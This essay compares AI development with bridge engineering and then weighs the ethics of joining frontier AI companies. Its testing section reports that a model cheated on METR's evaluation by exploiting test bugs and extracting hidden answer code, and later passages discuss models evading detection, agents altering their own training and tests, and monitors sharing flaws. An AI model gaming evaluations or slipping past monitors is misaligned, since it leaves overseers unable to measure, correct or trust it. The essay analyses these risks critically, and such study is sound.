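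AI companies operate far more openly, and millions of people choose to use their products. But using a chatbot is at most consent to its mistakes, not to the risk that a later, much more capable system escapes human control. People who never use the product would bear that risk equally. Polls give some idea of whether the public would consent if asked. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that 64% of American adults think AI is developing too fast, 27% think the speed is about right and 8% think it is too slow. About eight in ten say it is extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control.

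People who answer a poll about speed are neither consenting nor refusing, since they aren't told about a particular system or offered benefits in exchange. Opinions about new technology can also change once people have used it. But developers can't easily claim tacit consent when nearly two-thirds of the public in their largest home market say the work is moving too fast. They also can't safely rely on their own sense of what people would accept. According to Portfolio, a 2025 Pew Research Center survey found that 56% of AI experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next twenty years, compared with 17% of the American public.

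## Where AI systems differ from bridges

An engineer who has judged a bridge's risks acceptable can design it with methods engineers have relied on for generations. Someone working on AI first has to ask whether those methods apply to her product. Her duties depend on the answer, since a duty to test a design properly is hard to follow if nobody knows what a proper test would be.

How an AI system differs from a bridge depends on the kind of AI. A narrow AI system does one stated task, such as finding cracks in photographs of steel girders. A general-purpose model, like those behind chatbots and coding assistants, attempts almost anything its users ask. Several companies hope to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would match people at nearly all mental work. People disagree most sharply about engineering practice when it concerns AGI.

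### How engineers get something right the first time

Steven Byrnes, who researches AGI safety, worked from 2015 to 2021 as a physicist at an engineering firm. His colleagues built guidance systems for nuclear missiles and an instrument for the Parker Solar Probe, a spacecraft that flies through the sun's outer atmosphere. Byrnes didn't work on those projects directly and doesn't claim to be an expert, but his essay *Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?* clearly describes how such teams make things that must not fail.

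The team has to know exactly what the product should do and in what environment. The county's road bridge must carry the specified trucks in the expected winds and temperatures without collapsing or swaying more than a set amount. The team also needs a set of calculations that predicts the performance of the whole from the strength and tolerances of the parts. Because these calculations include the chance that a part will fail, they show where the structure needs backup parts, extra margin or regular inspection.

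Tests then check the model's numbers. Suppose the calculations predict that a girder will sag 12 millimetres under a test truck, and it sags 19. Although the girder held, the engineer now knows that her calculations are wrong somewhere, and she can't trust what they predict for heavier trucks. During construction, the team systematically compares what it builds with the design, and the design with what people need. All this requires staff who are careful even when nobody is watching, and an organisation that studies its near misses.

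The Parker instrument worked in the sun's atmosphere even though nobody could test it there. The team could test the instrument's resistance to heat and radiation on the ground, and understood it well enough to apply the results to conditions that no laboratory could reproduce.

### Behaviour that nobody wrote down

An engineer's seal on a set of plans certifies that the design meets its specification, a written statement of what the product must do, under what conditions and within what tolerances. Byrnes argues that nobody could write such a specification for AGI. His example is an AI that founds and runs a company, as Jeff Bezos did with Amazon. In 1994 nobody could have specified how to run a modern cloud computing business, because no such business existed. An AI that could do the same would be valuable because it did things its makers hadn't thought of, so they couldn't have listed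 the right actions beforehand.

Today's models have long written rules. One reader of the essay says that much of the safety work on systems like ChatGPT is writing a huge document on how the model should respond to things such as requests for a bioweapon or questions about medicine, and that the document grows as models become more capable. These rules are useful because they tell users what to expect and let outsiders see when a company's model breaks them. But an AI developer has to run the model to see what it does, whereas a bridge engineer can calculate from the drawings whether the deck will bend too far.

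AI developers write a training procedure that repeatedly adjusts a model's weights, the learned numbers that make it up, until its outputs score well, rather than designing its behaviour part by part. The largest models contain billions of weights or more, and hardly any of them corresponds to a requirement that someone wrote. When a girder turns out too weak, the engineer can look for the mistaken figure and correct it. The developer of a model that gives dangerous medical advice can train it further and check that the advice has stopped, but she often can't tell whether she has fixed the cause or only the cases she tested.

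This makes the duty to work only within one's competence hard to apply. Nobody is competent to build a general-purpose model in the way a structural engineer is competent to build a bridge, so a strict reading of NSPE's canon would forbid the work. On a milder reading, developers must state plainly what they don't understand and keep the model out of uses where that ignorance could kill someone. Responsibility is also harder to divide. A foundation specialist can seal the plans for a bridge's foundation, but no chemist can do the same for a model's chemistry knowledge, because it isn't in a separate part of the model.

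### Tests that mislead

Engineers have a duty to test a new design before the public relies on it, but a test is informative only if it resembles the product's use or if a good theory connects the two. Byrnes writes, in reply to a reader, that a car could work 99.99% of the time on a warm, dry indoor track and still fail in cold rain. He accepts that developers can make large language models (the text-trained systems behind chatbots) just as reliable at a specific task in a specific situation. But he doubts that they will stay reliable in strange situations, because when he wrote, nobody had made a model that resisted every jailbreak (an input that gets a model to do what its developers trained it to refuse).

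Unlike a girder, a capable model can also exploit the test. Volkswagen's diesel cars did this because engineers had programmed their software to detect emissions tests and cut the exhaust fumes during them. AI models have come to do something similar without being instructed to.

In June 2026 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tried to measure the 50% time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol, then OpenAI's new flagship. This is the length of the tasks that a model completes half the time, measured in the hours a person would need. eWEEK's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) points out that it isn't how long the model can run. METR (2026) detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same software. By cheating it means exploiting bugs in the test environment, or using strategies that the task forbids,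 instead of solving the task as intended. Some of the model's intermediate submissions contained code that would reveal information about the hidden tests. In another task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

The result depended heavily on how METR scored these attempts. Counting them as failures, which is METR's standard method, gave a time horizon of about 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5 to 40 hours. Counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours, far beyond the range in which METR trusts its tasks. Discarding them gave 71 hours, but left no data for several informative long tasks, and the interval ran from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR doesn't consider any of these figures robust. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* compares the problem to a bathroom scale that shows 130 pounds when someone is barefoot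 and over 3,000 when she wears boots.

Other benchmark scores and the long-term trend led METR to believe that the model's abilities were not far beyond those of the best existing models, so the 270-hour estimate is not good evidence that it could do tasks that long. The 11.3-hour estimate could also be wrong, because a model that cheats on a task might have been able to solve it honestly. METR also thinks that prompts and the wording of instructions affect how often models cheat, so the tests may be partly responsible. A bridge engineer would not open a bridge if its load test gave either 11 tonnes or 270, depending on how she read the gauge.

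The duty to make truthful public statements therefore takes more work in AI. Anyone who quoted only the 11.3-hour estimate would mislead people, even though METR measured it. METR published all three estimates and disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve its post. It says it changed no conclusions as a result, but that the public shouldn't treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight. An independent check of bridge drawings would be worth much less if the designer could veto the report.

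Better test results may not be reassuring either, whereas a series of clean inspections is good news about a bridge. METR took some comfort from how openly the model misbehaved, because this suggests that OpenAI would also notice something worse. If later models misbehaved much less, METR might worry more, since those models could have learned to evade detection.

### Identical copies and unlisted uses

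Engineers often guard against unexpected failures by duplicating parts. Suppose either of two cables can hold up a bridge deck, and each has a 1 in 100 chance of failing. If the failures are independent, the chance that both fail is 1 in 10,000. AI developers can try something similar by having two copies of a model check for dangerous actions. But the copies have the same weights, so they will probably miss many of the same actions. Suppose each copy misses 1 in 100 dangerous actions, and a tenth of those misses come from a flaw that both share. Then both copies will miss about 1 in 1,000 dangerous actions, roughly ten times as many as two independent checkers would.

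Another of Byrnes's readers is more hopeful. He writes that if 99.9% of the AIs in a datacentre behave well, engineers can use redundancy to build a reliable whole from unreliable parts, much as people build reliable institutions from unreliable people. This would work if the failures were random, but not if one unusual input made all the AIs fail in the same way at once. Ordinary software has this weakness too, since a bug in a brake controller can affect every car of that model on the same day.

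A bridge's designer can list nearly everything people will do with it, including a few abuses such as overloading, but nobody can do this for a general-purpose AI model. The model's developers still have a weaker duty to foresee broad kinds of misuse, such as writing malicious software. They can't claim to be unaware of any kind that is already familiar from earlier models.

Consent is harder to obtain for AI systems than for bridges. Someone who has never used AI can still lose her savings to a fraudster who uses it, and no elected body could give the consent by proxy that Martin and Schinzinger describe for everyone a model released worldwide could affect.

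### A product that acts

Unlike a bridge, an AI system can make decisions. The philosophers Lode Lauwaert and Ann-Katrien Oimann, whom the University of Texas site Ethics Unwrapped quotes, think that AI developers must consider possible harms "even more carefully than other tech designers" because they hand decisions over to a technology whose choices they often can't predict. That seems right. A developer can't excuse herself by saying that the AI made a harmful decision, because she released a product that makes decisions, knowing that she couldn't predict them.

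AI also helps to build AI. Companies let coding agents, which are models that write and run programs with limited supervision, work on the companies' internal software. Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, analysed this arrangement at a generic AI company reconstructed from public documents. They consider the risk of losing control especially acute when agents can change the company's code and infrastructure, and potentially the systems that train and test the agents themselves. One of their concerns is a 30-minute delay in monitoring, which is long given how fast an agent can act.

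NSPE's code forbids engineers to sign plans that someone else prepared outside their direction and control. An AI developer who approves hundreds of changes without time to read them breaks the spirit of that rule, even if her company counts her approval as a review. The consequences can also outlast the product. If an agent with an undetected flaw writes the tests for its successor, the flaw may get into both the new model and its tests.

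In mid-2026 people still had to do much of this work. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) places Sol below the company's "High" threshold for AI self-improvement, and METR did not believe the model would enable fully automated AI research. METR based this view partly on the kind of evidence that cheating had made hard to interpret.

### The case for established practice

Not everyone accepts that these differences matter so much. Joshua Achiam, an AI researcher then at OpenAI, wrote on Twitter in 2021 that the wholesale rejection of other fields' safety practices was "one of the dumbest mistakes" that otherwise very smart people had ever made. The next year he complained that almost nobody working on AGI wanted to write a specification, which he pictured as hundreds of pages giving specific behaviours and acceptable error tolerances for each area of application. Achiam says he worries about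 human extinction from AI. He later led OpenAI's mission alignment team, became chief futurist when the company disbanded it (Platformer, *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*), and has since left (Axios, *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh*, 2026).

The best support for Achiam comes from Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT whose work he has recommended. In *A powerful new approach to loss prevention*, Leveson (2026) argues that many modern accidents happen even though the components work as designed. In 2014, operators at Shell's chemical plant in Moerdijk, in the Netherlands, were restarting a reactor after maintenance when unforeseen reactions produced gas and the pressure rose. A protection system designed to keep liquid out of the flare, where the plant burns off waste gas, then closed the path to it. This trapped the gas, and the reactor exploded. A more reliable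 protection system would not have helped, because it would have closed the same path.

Leveson's alternative is called STAMP, for System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes. Engineers who use it list the states that a system must never enter, such as a pressure above some value, and then ask who or what keeps the system out of them. In STPA, a related method for finding hazards, analysts first identify the losses to avoid and the hazardous states that could lead to them. They then map who controls what and what information each controller gets back, and they include managers and regulators on the map along with the machines. Finally, they look for control actions that would be unsafe and work out how each could come about.

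This answers part of Byrnes's objection, because nobody has to list everything an AI should do. One commenter on his essay gives the example of a device that must never be struck by lightning. Its designers don't have to specify all its movements, only keep it indoors during thunderstorms.

Some evidence supports the method. Expert teams analysed the same fertilizer plant with STPA and with HAZOP, an older method that looks for deviations from intended operation. Neither team knew about a hydrogen fire that happened once the plant was running. The HAZOP team recommended 436 actions but missed a requirement for shutting off a gas valve that mattered in the fire. The STPA team identified the causes of the fire with less than half the people and in less than half the time. The comparison covered only one plant, and Leveson has an interest in the result, though she says that scientific comparisons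 in the process industry are just beginning.

Carlucci and colleagues show what such methods can find at an AI company. One hazard they list is that the safeguards don't match what the model can do. They also compared AI companies' published safety frameworks, and the relevant laws, with what a complete system of control would need. These sources identify someone who can expand a model's deployment, but nobody with the authority to cut it back or to pause or restrict the model. Companies may have undisclosed internal arrangements that cover these gaps. Still, no test of the model would have revealed a gap like this, and a company can fill it without understanding the model's weights, which strongly supports Achiam's argument.

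The model itself is harder to control. A limit on pressure works because engineers can measure pressure and a valve can lower it, but nobody can reliably measure whether a model is deceiving its developers. Byrnes considers giving an AI a list of prohibitions, such as a ban on breaking the law. If the AI obeys only the letter of the list, he argues, a smart enough one will find loopholes however long the list is. If it obeys the spirit, "Don't do bad things" should work as well as 300 pages. He is right that a longer list doesn't make the AI comply, but he slightly understates its value, because it also tells the AI what its makers consider bad in hard cases, where that isn't obvious.

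Leveson also considers it infeasible to assure the safety of a complex software system after building it, and wants engineers to design safety in from the start. But developers of general-purpose models learn much about their models only after training them, so they can follow her advice far more easily for the access controls and monitoring around a model than for the model itself. They also can't set a numerical reliability target. Carlucci and colleagues find no established way to break a loss of control into steps and assign each a probability, no catastrophic case to count, and no mature tests of how models tend to behave. General-purpose AI has no risk-management standard yet.

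Byrnes regards engineering practices as the bare minimum for anything that must work the first time, and says that if they seem impossible for AGI, researchers had better "shut up and do the impossible". He and Achiam therefore disagree mainly about what is missing. Achiam thinks researchers need to sit down and do the work, while Byrnes thinks they first need an understanding of AI motivation that nobody has. For models under close human supervision, Achiam has the better argument, because a lack of procedures can do a lot of harm and people know how to write them. For a system that could act faster than any supervisor and entrench its own power, Achiam's specification would leave Byrnes's problem unsolved.

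### Where conventional engineering works

Achiam's side is most clearly right about narrow AI. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) lists fields where engineers already have demanding safety standards, such as flight control, collision avoidance and anti-lock braking. An AI component with one task can often fit into systems built to those standards.

The crack detector's specification could require it to find at least 99% of cracks wider than a millimetre in daylight photographs taken from no more than five metres away. A detector that misses 1% of cracks has about a 5% chance (0.99³⁰⁰) of finding 300 in a row. An engineer who tests it on 300 cracks and sees no misses can therefore be 95% confident that it meets the requirement. To show a miss rate below 1 in 10,000, she would need about 30,000 cracks without a miss.

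These figures apply only if the test photographs are like those the detector will process in use. Here too the engineer can't calculate the system's performance from its parts, and small changes can matter. Ethics Unwrapped describes how a strip of black tape on a 35 mph sign made a Tesla's camera read 85, and the car sped up. But when the task is narrow, she can limit the damage by conventional means. She can have a human inspector take over whenever the light is poor, and a car's designers can cap its speed with simple software they fully understand.

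### When engineers didn't understand bridges

Defenders of ordinary practice can also reply that bridges were once no better understood than AI is now. Engineers built them before they had the theory, some collapsed, and the standards came afterwards.

On 29 August 1907 a half-built bridge over the St Lawrence near Quebec City collapsed. *Collapse of the Quebec Bridge, 1907* reports that 75 workers died and only 11 of those on the span survived. The Royal Commission's *Quebec Bridge Inquiry Report* (1908) traced the collapse to the defective design of the lower chords, large steel members under compression. The weather was normal and the steel was good. The designers had also underestimated the bridge's weight and never corrected the figure, an error that would have condemned the structure even if the chords had been strong enough.

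The Commission concluded that engineers did not know enough about steel columns to design such a bridge economically. But if they had recognized their ignorance, they could have built an unquestionably safe one by paying for considerably more steel. They could also have run experiments first. After the collapse, one-third scale copies of the members "failed explosively" under load, according to Engineers Ireland.

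Engineers can make a bridge safer by adding metal, but AI developers have no known equivalent. The nearest thing is to restrict what a model can access and do, which makes it less useful, much as extra steel makes a bridge more expensive. METR's results show that, unlike a beam, a model may do something like looking for a way around its safety margin.

Those in charge at Quebec didn't need a theory of columns to meet their duty to protect the workers. The Commission found that after 27 August nobody could have saved the bridge, but that better judgement by those in charge might have saved the workers. The Canadian Encyclopedia reports that the Commission severely criticized John Deans, the bridge company's chief engineer, for letting work continue when the danger was obvious. People who don't fully understand a system can still act on clear signs that it is about to fail.

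The Tacoma Narrows Bridge in Washington State is a closer parallel to AI, because its designers did not account for a whole type of failure. It twisted apart in a fairly light wind in November 1940, only four months after opening. *The Failure of the Tacoma Narrows Bridge* (Ammann, von Karman and Woodruff, 1941), a report to the federal government, concluded that the bridge was "well designed and built to resist safely all static forces", that is, steady forces, including those from wind (quoted in STRUCTURE magazine, 2022). The bridge was destroyed by oscillation instead. As Live Science explains, the twisting changed the angle at which the wind met the deck, so the deck took in more energy and twisted further, until the motion sustained itself. Engineers would have had no warning of this from a high reliability index for static loads.

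Jon Excell, looking back at *The Engineer*'s 1941 coverage, notes that such forces had already wrecked lighter and shorter suspension bridges, but engineers hadn't realised they could affect one as large as Tacoma. An AI developer takes a similar risk when she assumes a problem in small models won't matter in a large one.

The historical claim is largely true. The usual reply is that bridge failures were local and that people could learn from them. Bridgeforum's *Bridge Failure Database* gives "limited knowledge" as the cause at Tacoma and records no deaths. According to the Washington State transport department's *Tacoma Narrows Bridge history*, investigators concluded that engineers poorly understood aerodynamic forces and needed to test their designs. Learning was harder at Quebec, where a second accident killed 13 men in 1916, a year before the bridge was finished. But both times investigators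 could study the wreck, and engineers elsewhere could change their designs.

People can learn from most AI failures in the same way. For example, OpenAI's internal monitoring caught the incidents that the company shared with METR. But trial and error works only while people can still correct their mistakes. *If AI alignment is only as hard as building the steam engine* describes the first steam-powered vehicle, which Nicolas-Joseph Cugnot developed in 1769 without brakes and allegedly crashed into a wall. Earlier steam pumps stayed in one place, so they didn't need brakes. The essay argues that an AI much smarter than people could present an equally new problem and give its makers no second try. One commenter finds this very unlikely, because technology has historically developed gradually and under the influence of human values.

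Byrnes thinks that gradual progress wouldn't settle the matter. If someone fears that a nuclear weapon of a certain size might ignite the atmosphere, he says, setting off one a tenth as large and then one a fifth as large doesn't help. The comparison is slightly unfair, since small explosions could supply measurements for a calculation like LA-602. But without such a calculation, a run of successes can't show where the danger starts. There is also little time to develop standards. *Engineering a Safer World*, an essay applying Leveson's book of the same name to AI, quotes her remark that standards can take years, while AI companies release new models every few months.

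A developer should therefore work out before release which failures she could correct afterwards, and use trial and error only for those. The table below shows how far each of the bridge engineer's duties applies to AI systems. None of the substitutes in its last column is as strong as a calculation that tests have confirmed.

| Bridge-building duty | Narrow AI | General-purpose AI | What could replace or support it |
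|---|---|---|---|
| Write a specification and certify that the design meets it | Carries over | Partly, for particular products and forbidden outcomes | A list of unacceptable states, with a named person responsible for preventing each |
| Understand how the parts produce the performance | Partly; statistics fill some of the gap | Not yet | Research on how models work, and tight limits on access until it succeeds |
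| Test in the conditions of use | Carries over if someone monitors those conditions | Partly; new uses and surroundings keep appearing | Gradual release, monitoring, and rules for when to stop |
| Report test results truthfully | Carries over | Carries over, but takes more work | Results under every scoring rule, and evaluators whose reports the developer can't veto |
| Provide margins and backups | Carries over if the backups work differently | Weakly; copies share flaws | Checks by people, simple software and separately trained models |
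| Foresee uses and misuse | Carries over | Only for broad kinds of use | Limits on use, and a watch for new kinds of misuse |
| Obtain consent, directly or by proxy | Carries over where the exposure is local | Poorly; no body represents everyone exposed | Public regulation, international agreement and disclosure of what developers don't know |
| Supervise the work and take responsibility for it | Carries over | Weakened when AI does much of the building | People with enough time to review changes and the authority to stop them |
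| Learn from failures | Carries over | Only for failures that people can still correct | Reports of near misses, and proof of safety before any step that nobody could reverse |
| Warn people of danger | Carries over | Carries over | No substitute needed, but developers need to know whom to warn |

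## Deciding whether to take part

An engineer who refuses to seal plans for a bridge with girders that are too light seldom has to worry that another engineer will seal them, because every licensed engineer must meet the same standard and could lose her licence for ignoring it. Many other projects have no such standard, so one person's refusal may change only who does the harm. Chemists offered weapons work have long faced this problem, as do people now considering a job at a frontier AI company, meaning one that trains the most capable general-purpose models.

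### George and the keener rival

The philosopher Bernard Williams set out the problem in his half of *Utilitarianism for and against* (1973), written with J. J. C. Smart. In his example, George has just finished a doctorate in chemistry and can't find a job. His health is poor, his wife has to work to support the family, and the strain is hurting their small children. An older chemist can get him a decently paid job in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons. George opposes such weapons and says he can't accept. The older man answers that the laboratory will carry on without him, and that the job will go to a contemporary of George's who has no such scruples and would probably push the research along faster. He wants George there partly because this rival's zeal alarms him.

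A utilitarian judges an act by its consequences for everyone's welfare. Williams thinks she must tell George to accept the job, and must find the answer obvious, because his family gains and the research goes more slowly with him doing it. Many people would doubt that this is the right answer. Williams argues that the utilitarian can't avoid it by saying George's guilt would outweigh the benefits, because if accepting is right, she has to regard his guilt as irrational and can't consistently give it much weight. He also thinks she can't appeal to the example George sets, since hardly anyone is watching him and other chemists have probably made up their minds already.

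The older chemist's argument rests on George's replaceability, the degree to which someone else would do the same work if he declined it. *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It* (Glover, 1975) discusses a scientist who excuses weapons work in this way, as well as people who say that their own contribution is too small to matter. In Glover's example of the second excuse, a hundred armed bandits raid a village where a hundred people each have a bowl of a hundred beans. Every bandit takes one bean from every bowl. No villager could notice the loss of a single bean, but together the bandits take everyone's lunch. Glover holds each bandit responsible for his fraction of the total. By the same reasoning, a mathematician whose theorem is among millions in an AI company's training data can't excuse herself by saying that one theorem adds little. She would have to show that the company could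 get the same benefit without it.

Glover was more willing to accept the excuse "if I don't do it, someone else will" when someone equally able really would step in. But he warned that a choice can have side effects, such as influencing what other people are willing to do.

### What a refusal prevents

Numbers make the argument easier to judge. Suppose a job contributes 1 unit of expected harm, such as one expected death. If the person offered it declines, there is an 80% chance that the employer hires someone 90% as productive and a 20% chance that the job stays unfilled. The expected harm after a refusal is 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72 units, so declining prevents 0.28 units.

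She is therefore wrong to think that refusing would prevent the whole unit, and equally wrong to think that it would prevent nothing. The answer depends heavily on the two inputs:

| Situation | Chance that someone fills the post | Replacement's productivity | Harm that declining prevents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 80% | 90% | 0.28 |
| A queue of equally good applicants | 100% | 100% | 0 |
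| A rare specialist | 40% | 60% | 0.76 |
| A keener rival, as in George's case | 100% | 110% | −0.10 |

George's refusal would increase the harm, because a more productive person would take his place in the laboratory. By contrast, an engineer who refuses to seal the plans for an unsafe bridge prevents nearly all of the harm if the licensing board does its job, because hardly anyone else can lawfully replace her.

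The calculation assumes that harm rises in proportion to productivity. That is plausible for someone who makes nerve gas, but not for a safety officer, whose replacement could do more harm by being worse at the job. The calculation also assumes that a replacement starts at once. If finding one takes six months of a three-year project, and the project never makes up the lost time, a refusal prevents a sixth of the harm even when an equally good replacement is certain.

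Another assumption is that the replacement would otherwise have done work that was neither harmful nor useful. Suppose instead that she would have contributed 0.5 units of harm at a rival laboratory, which does not fill her place when she leaves. Declining then prevents a further 0.8 × 0.5, or 0.40 units, for a total of 0.68. If she would have been developing vaccines, declining deprives the world of some of that work.

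A full comparison should also include any good that the person could do. Say she would prevent 0.5 units of harm by making the project safer from inside, while a replacement would prevent 0.2. Since there is an 80% chance of a replacement, the project would avoid an average of 0.16 units of harm without her. Her presence adds the other 0.34, slightly more than the 0.28 that declining would prevent, so she should join. But if declining let her prevent another 0.1 units in a different job, such as testing the product independently, she should decline. She should also decline if she would prevent only 0.4 units from inside, because her presence would then add only 0.24. In that case, overrating her influence by a quarter would lead her to the wrong choice, and most people who want a job have a motive to overrate their influence.

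In *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference* (2014), William MacAskill, a philosopher who helped found the effective altruism movement, argued that a person who means to give away much of a high salary can do more good in a lucrative but morally controversial career than in many charity jobs. He reasoned that someone else would do the controversial work anyway, but probably wouldn't donate the money. Three years later, he and Benjamin Todd were much more cautious in an article for 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice. They concluded that taking a job whose direct effects are seriously harmful is nearly always a mistake, even when the benefits seem larger. The calculation was the same, but they now gave more weight to the chance of getting it wrong and to the possibility that doing harm for a good end is impermissible.

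### Complicity

Philosophers who write about complicity, the moral responsibility a person incurs by contributing to a wrong that others commit, think that the replaceability calculation leaves out what a group could prevent together and what each person contributes. Suppose ten equally good chemists apply for one post making weapons. Each can truthfully say that her refusal alone would prevent nothing, but the harm wouldn't happen if all ten refused, and whoever accepts has helped to make the weapons.

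Christopher Kutz, in *Complicity* (2000), uses the Allied firebombing of Dresden in February 1945 as an example. So many aircraft took part that the city would have burned just as badly without any one crew. On a strict reading of the replaceability argument, nobody in any of the aircraft did anything wrong. Kutz thinks people are accountable for what a group does when they intentionally take part, whether or not their part changes the result, so he holds all the crews accountable for the destruction.

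That seems right about Dresden, but it would make many people complicit, including the laboratory's cleaner and perhaps the taxpayers who fund it. Chiara Lepora and Robert Goodin's *On Complicity and Compromise* (2013) treats complicity as a matter of degree. The blame grows with how bad the wrong is, how much the person's act contributed or could easily have contributed to it, and how far she shared the wrongdoers' purpose. It also depends on whether she acted voluntarily and knew what she was helping with. Lepora and Goodin accept that complicity can be the right choice overall. One of their main examples is the refugee camps in Zaire after the Rwandan genocide of 1994, where aid workers fed hungry families and, unavoidably, the killers who controlled the camps. Some humanitarian teams withdrew, and Lepora and Goodin think those that stayed could be both complicit and justified.

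By these measures George would be less to blame than his rival, because he would be acting under severe pressure and wants the research to fail. But he would know exactly what he was contributing to, and he would be doing skilled work at the centre of the project, so he would bear some blame even if the calculation favoured accepting. He would also have duties that an ordinary employee doesn't, such as making a serious effort to limit what the laboratory achieves.

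Another problem with the older chemist's plan is that it does good only if George works more slowly than the man who would replace him. Nobody can complain if that is his normal pace, but if he works slowly on purpose, he is deceiving his employer. Anyone who joins a project to hold it back breaks the engineers' canons on loyalty and deception every day.

### Integrity

Pomona College's *Utilitarianism and Integrity* (2021), a set of lecture notes, distinguishes two objections in Williams's essay. The first is that utilitarianism makes us responsible for too much, including what other people do. The second is that nobody can think like a utilitarian and keep her integrity.

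The first complaint concerns what Williams calls negative responsibility. If only the state of the world matters, then I am as responsible for what I fail to prevent as for what I do. In his second story, Jim, a botanist, arrives in a South American town where soldiers are about to shoot twenty captives. The captain offers to release nineteen if Jim kills one. If Jim refuses, a soldier named Pedro will shoot all twenty. Williams agrees that the deaths would be an outcome of Jim's refusal, but denies that Jim would have made Pedro shoot. If the captain then claimed that Jim's refusal left him no alternative, he would be lying. The same is true of a laboratory that says its rivals force it to do dangerous work. The rivals' actions may be a good reason to continue, but the laboratory still makes the choice.

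Integrity concerns the commitments that give a person's life its shape, such as George's opposition to chemical weapons. Williams thinks it is absurd to ask George to set this commitment aside whenever the sum of everyone's preferences goes against it, because his actions would then no longer come from his own convictions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bernard Williams* describes much of Williams's work as an attempt to stop moral theory from alienating people in this way.

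An obvious reply is that George is being self-indulgent. He avoids the work while a keener man makes more weapons, and the people those weapons kill won't care about his integrity. Williams answers that this reply adds no new consideration. To accept it, George would have to treat his revulsion as an unpleasant feeling to be weighed against other feelings, when for him it expresses the belief that the work is wrong. That is a fair answer about George, whose refusal would make only a modest and uncertain difference. It is much weaker in Jim's case, where nineteen more people will certainly die if he refuses, and Williams disputes only that the utilitarian answer there is *obvious*.

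Caring about integrity also doesn't show a person which commitments are worth having, since the rival may be just as devoted to weapons research as George is opposed to it. But it can make her suspicious of a calculation if following it would mean spending years on something she believes is wrong for a gain of a few hundredths of a unit.

### Rotblat and Wiener

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, went to Los Alamos in early 1944 because he feared that Germany would build an atomic bomb first, and thought that only an Allied bomb could deter Hitler from using it. Late that year he learned that the Germans had given up their project, asked to leave, and was gone by the end of December. Four decades later, in *Leaving the Bomb Project* (1985), he also recalled a dinner at which General Leslie Groves, who ran the American programme, said its real purpose was to subdue the Soviets. Rotblat had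 a personal reason to go too, since his wife was trapped in Poland, but people usually describe him as the only scientist who left the project on moral grounds before it produced a bomb.

Rotblat gave several reasons why others stayed. The most common was curiosity about whether the calculations would prove right, and many of these physicists wanted to debate how the bomb should be used only after the test. Others thought the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan quickly. Some agreed with Rotblat but feared for their careers. He thought the majority had no scruples and were content to let other people decide.

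Saving lives was a serious reason for physicists to stay on the atomic bomb project. Waiting until after the test to debate the bomb's use was a bad one, because by then they had handed over the bomb and lost most of their say. Many had joined for the same reason as Joseph Rotblat, the fear that Germany would build a bomb first. When that reason lapsed, they found another and carried on, while Rotblat, who had treated it as a condition of taking part, left.

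His departure didn't noticeably delay the test seven months later, so by the replaceability argument it had a value of about zero. He later helped found the Pugwash conferences, where scientists from both sides of the Cold War discussed disarmament, and shared the 1995 Nobel Peace Prize with them. His having left may not explain this later work, since Victor Weisskopf, who had stayed at Los Alamos, also attended the first Pugwash conference.

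Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, spent part of the Second World War working out how to predict an aircraft's path so that anti-aircraft guns could hit it. After the war, an engineer at Boeing asked him for a copy of a wartime report to use in work on guided missiles. Wiener refused, and *The Atlantic* published his letter in January 1947 as *A Scientist Rebels*. He expected such missiles to kill civilians indiscriminately, and wrote that he would publish nothing more that could do damage in the hands of irresponsible militarists. Many of his colleagues continued doing military research because they thought the country needed it against the Soviet Union.

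Wiener admitted that Boeing could get the report from someone else if it tried hard enough, so his refusal was only a formal protest, but he was glad of the chance to raise the question in public. Raising the question is a respectable reason to refuse, but it worked because he was already famous. An unknown mathematician who sent the same letter would have had to justify refusing on grounds of complicity or integrity.

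### The case for joining a frontier AI company

People who think that advanced AI might kill everyone disagree sharply about whether to work for the companies building it. In *Debate*, a written exchange, Ben Pace and Lawrence Chan argued the question on the shared assumption that these companies risk human extinction or permanent tyranny. They assigned the sides at random, so neither was necessarily giving his own opinion, and they spent under two hours looking for the strongest arguments.

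Pace had to defend joining. His best reason was a concrete way the person's work could avert the disaster, and he thought even a 10% chance of success would be enough. Someone might also join a partly corrupt institution to limit the damage, and resign publicly if it did something unusually bad. A senior employee could use her position to tell outsiders how dangerous the work is. Pace was much less sure about joining just to have power there, because if everyone who opposed a project reasoned this way, its opponents would end up building it.

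Access is the most practical argument. Some safety research requires a model's weights, or more computing power than a university can afford, and outsiders seldom get either. Joe Carlsmith (2025), in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, explains why he left a grant-making foundation to help write the document that states how Anthropic's model, Claude, should behave. He thought this work was worth trying, that it suited him unusually well, and that he would learn how AI developers really operate. He also listed things that companies are well placed to do for everyone's safety, such as publishing alarming results about their own models. (He is wary of any plan that relies on a company doing so at a crippling cost to its business.)

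Carlsmith joined despite thinking the work was unsafe. He puts the chance that this technology destroys humanity's future at 10 percent or more, and thinks that in a wiser and better coordinated world nobody would allow any company, including Anthropic, to build superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) given current knowledge. In his view, the only viable justification for trying is that someone else will do it anyway, which is the older chemist's argument applied to a whole company.

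The most ambitious reason for joining is to keep a more careful developer in the lead. One reader of the Pace and Chan debate complained that it left this reason out, and compared it with the fear of a German bomb that drove many Manhattan Project scientists. People in a race often overestimate their rivals, and the reader noted that the Germans turned out to be nowhere close to a bomb. Rotblat was unusual in leaving the project when he found this out.

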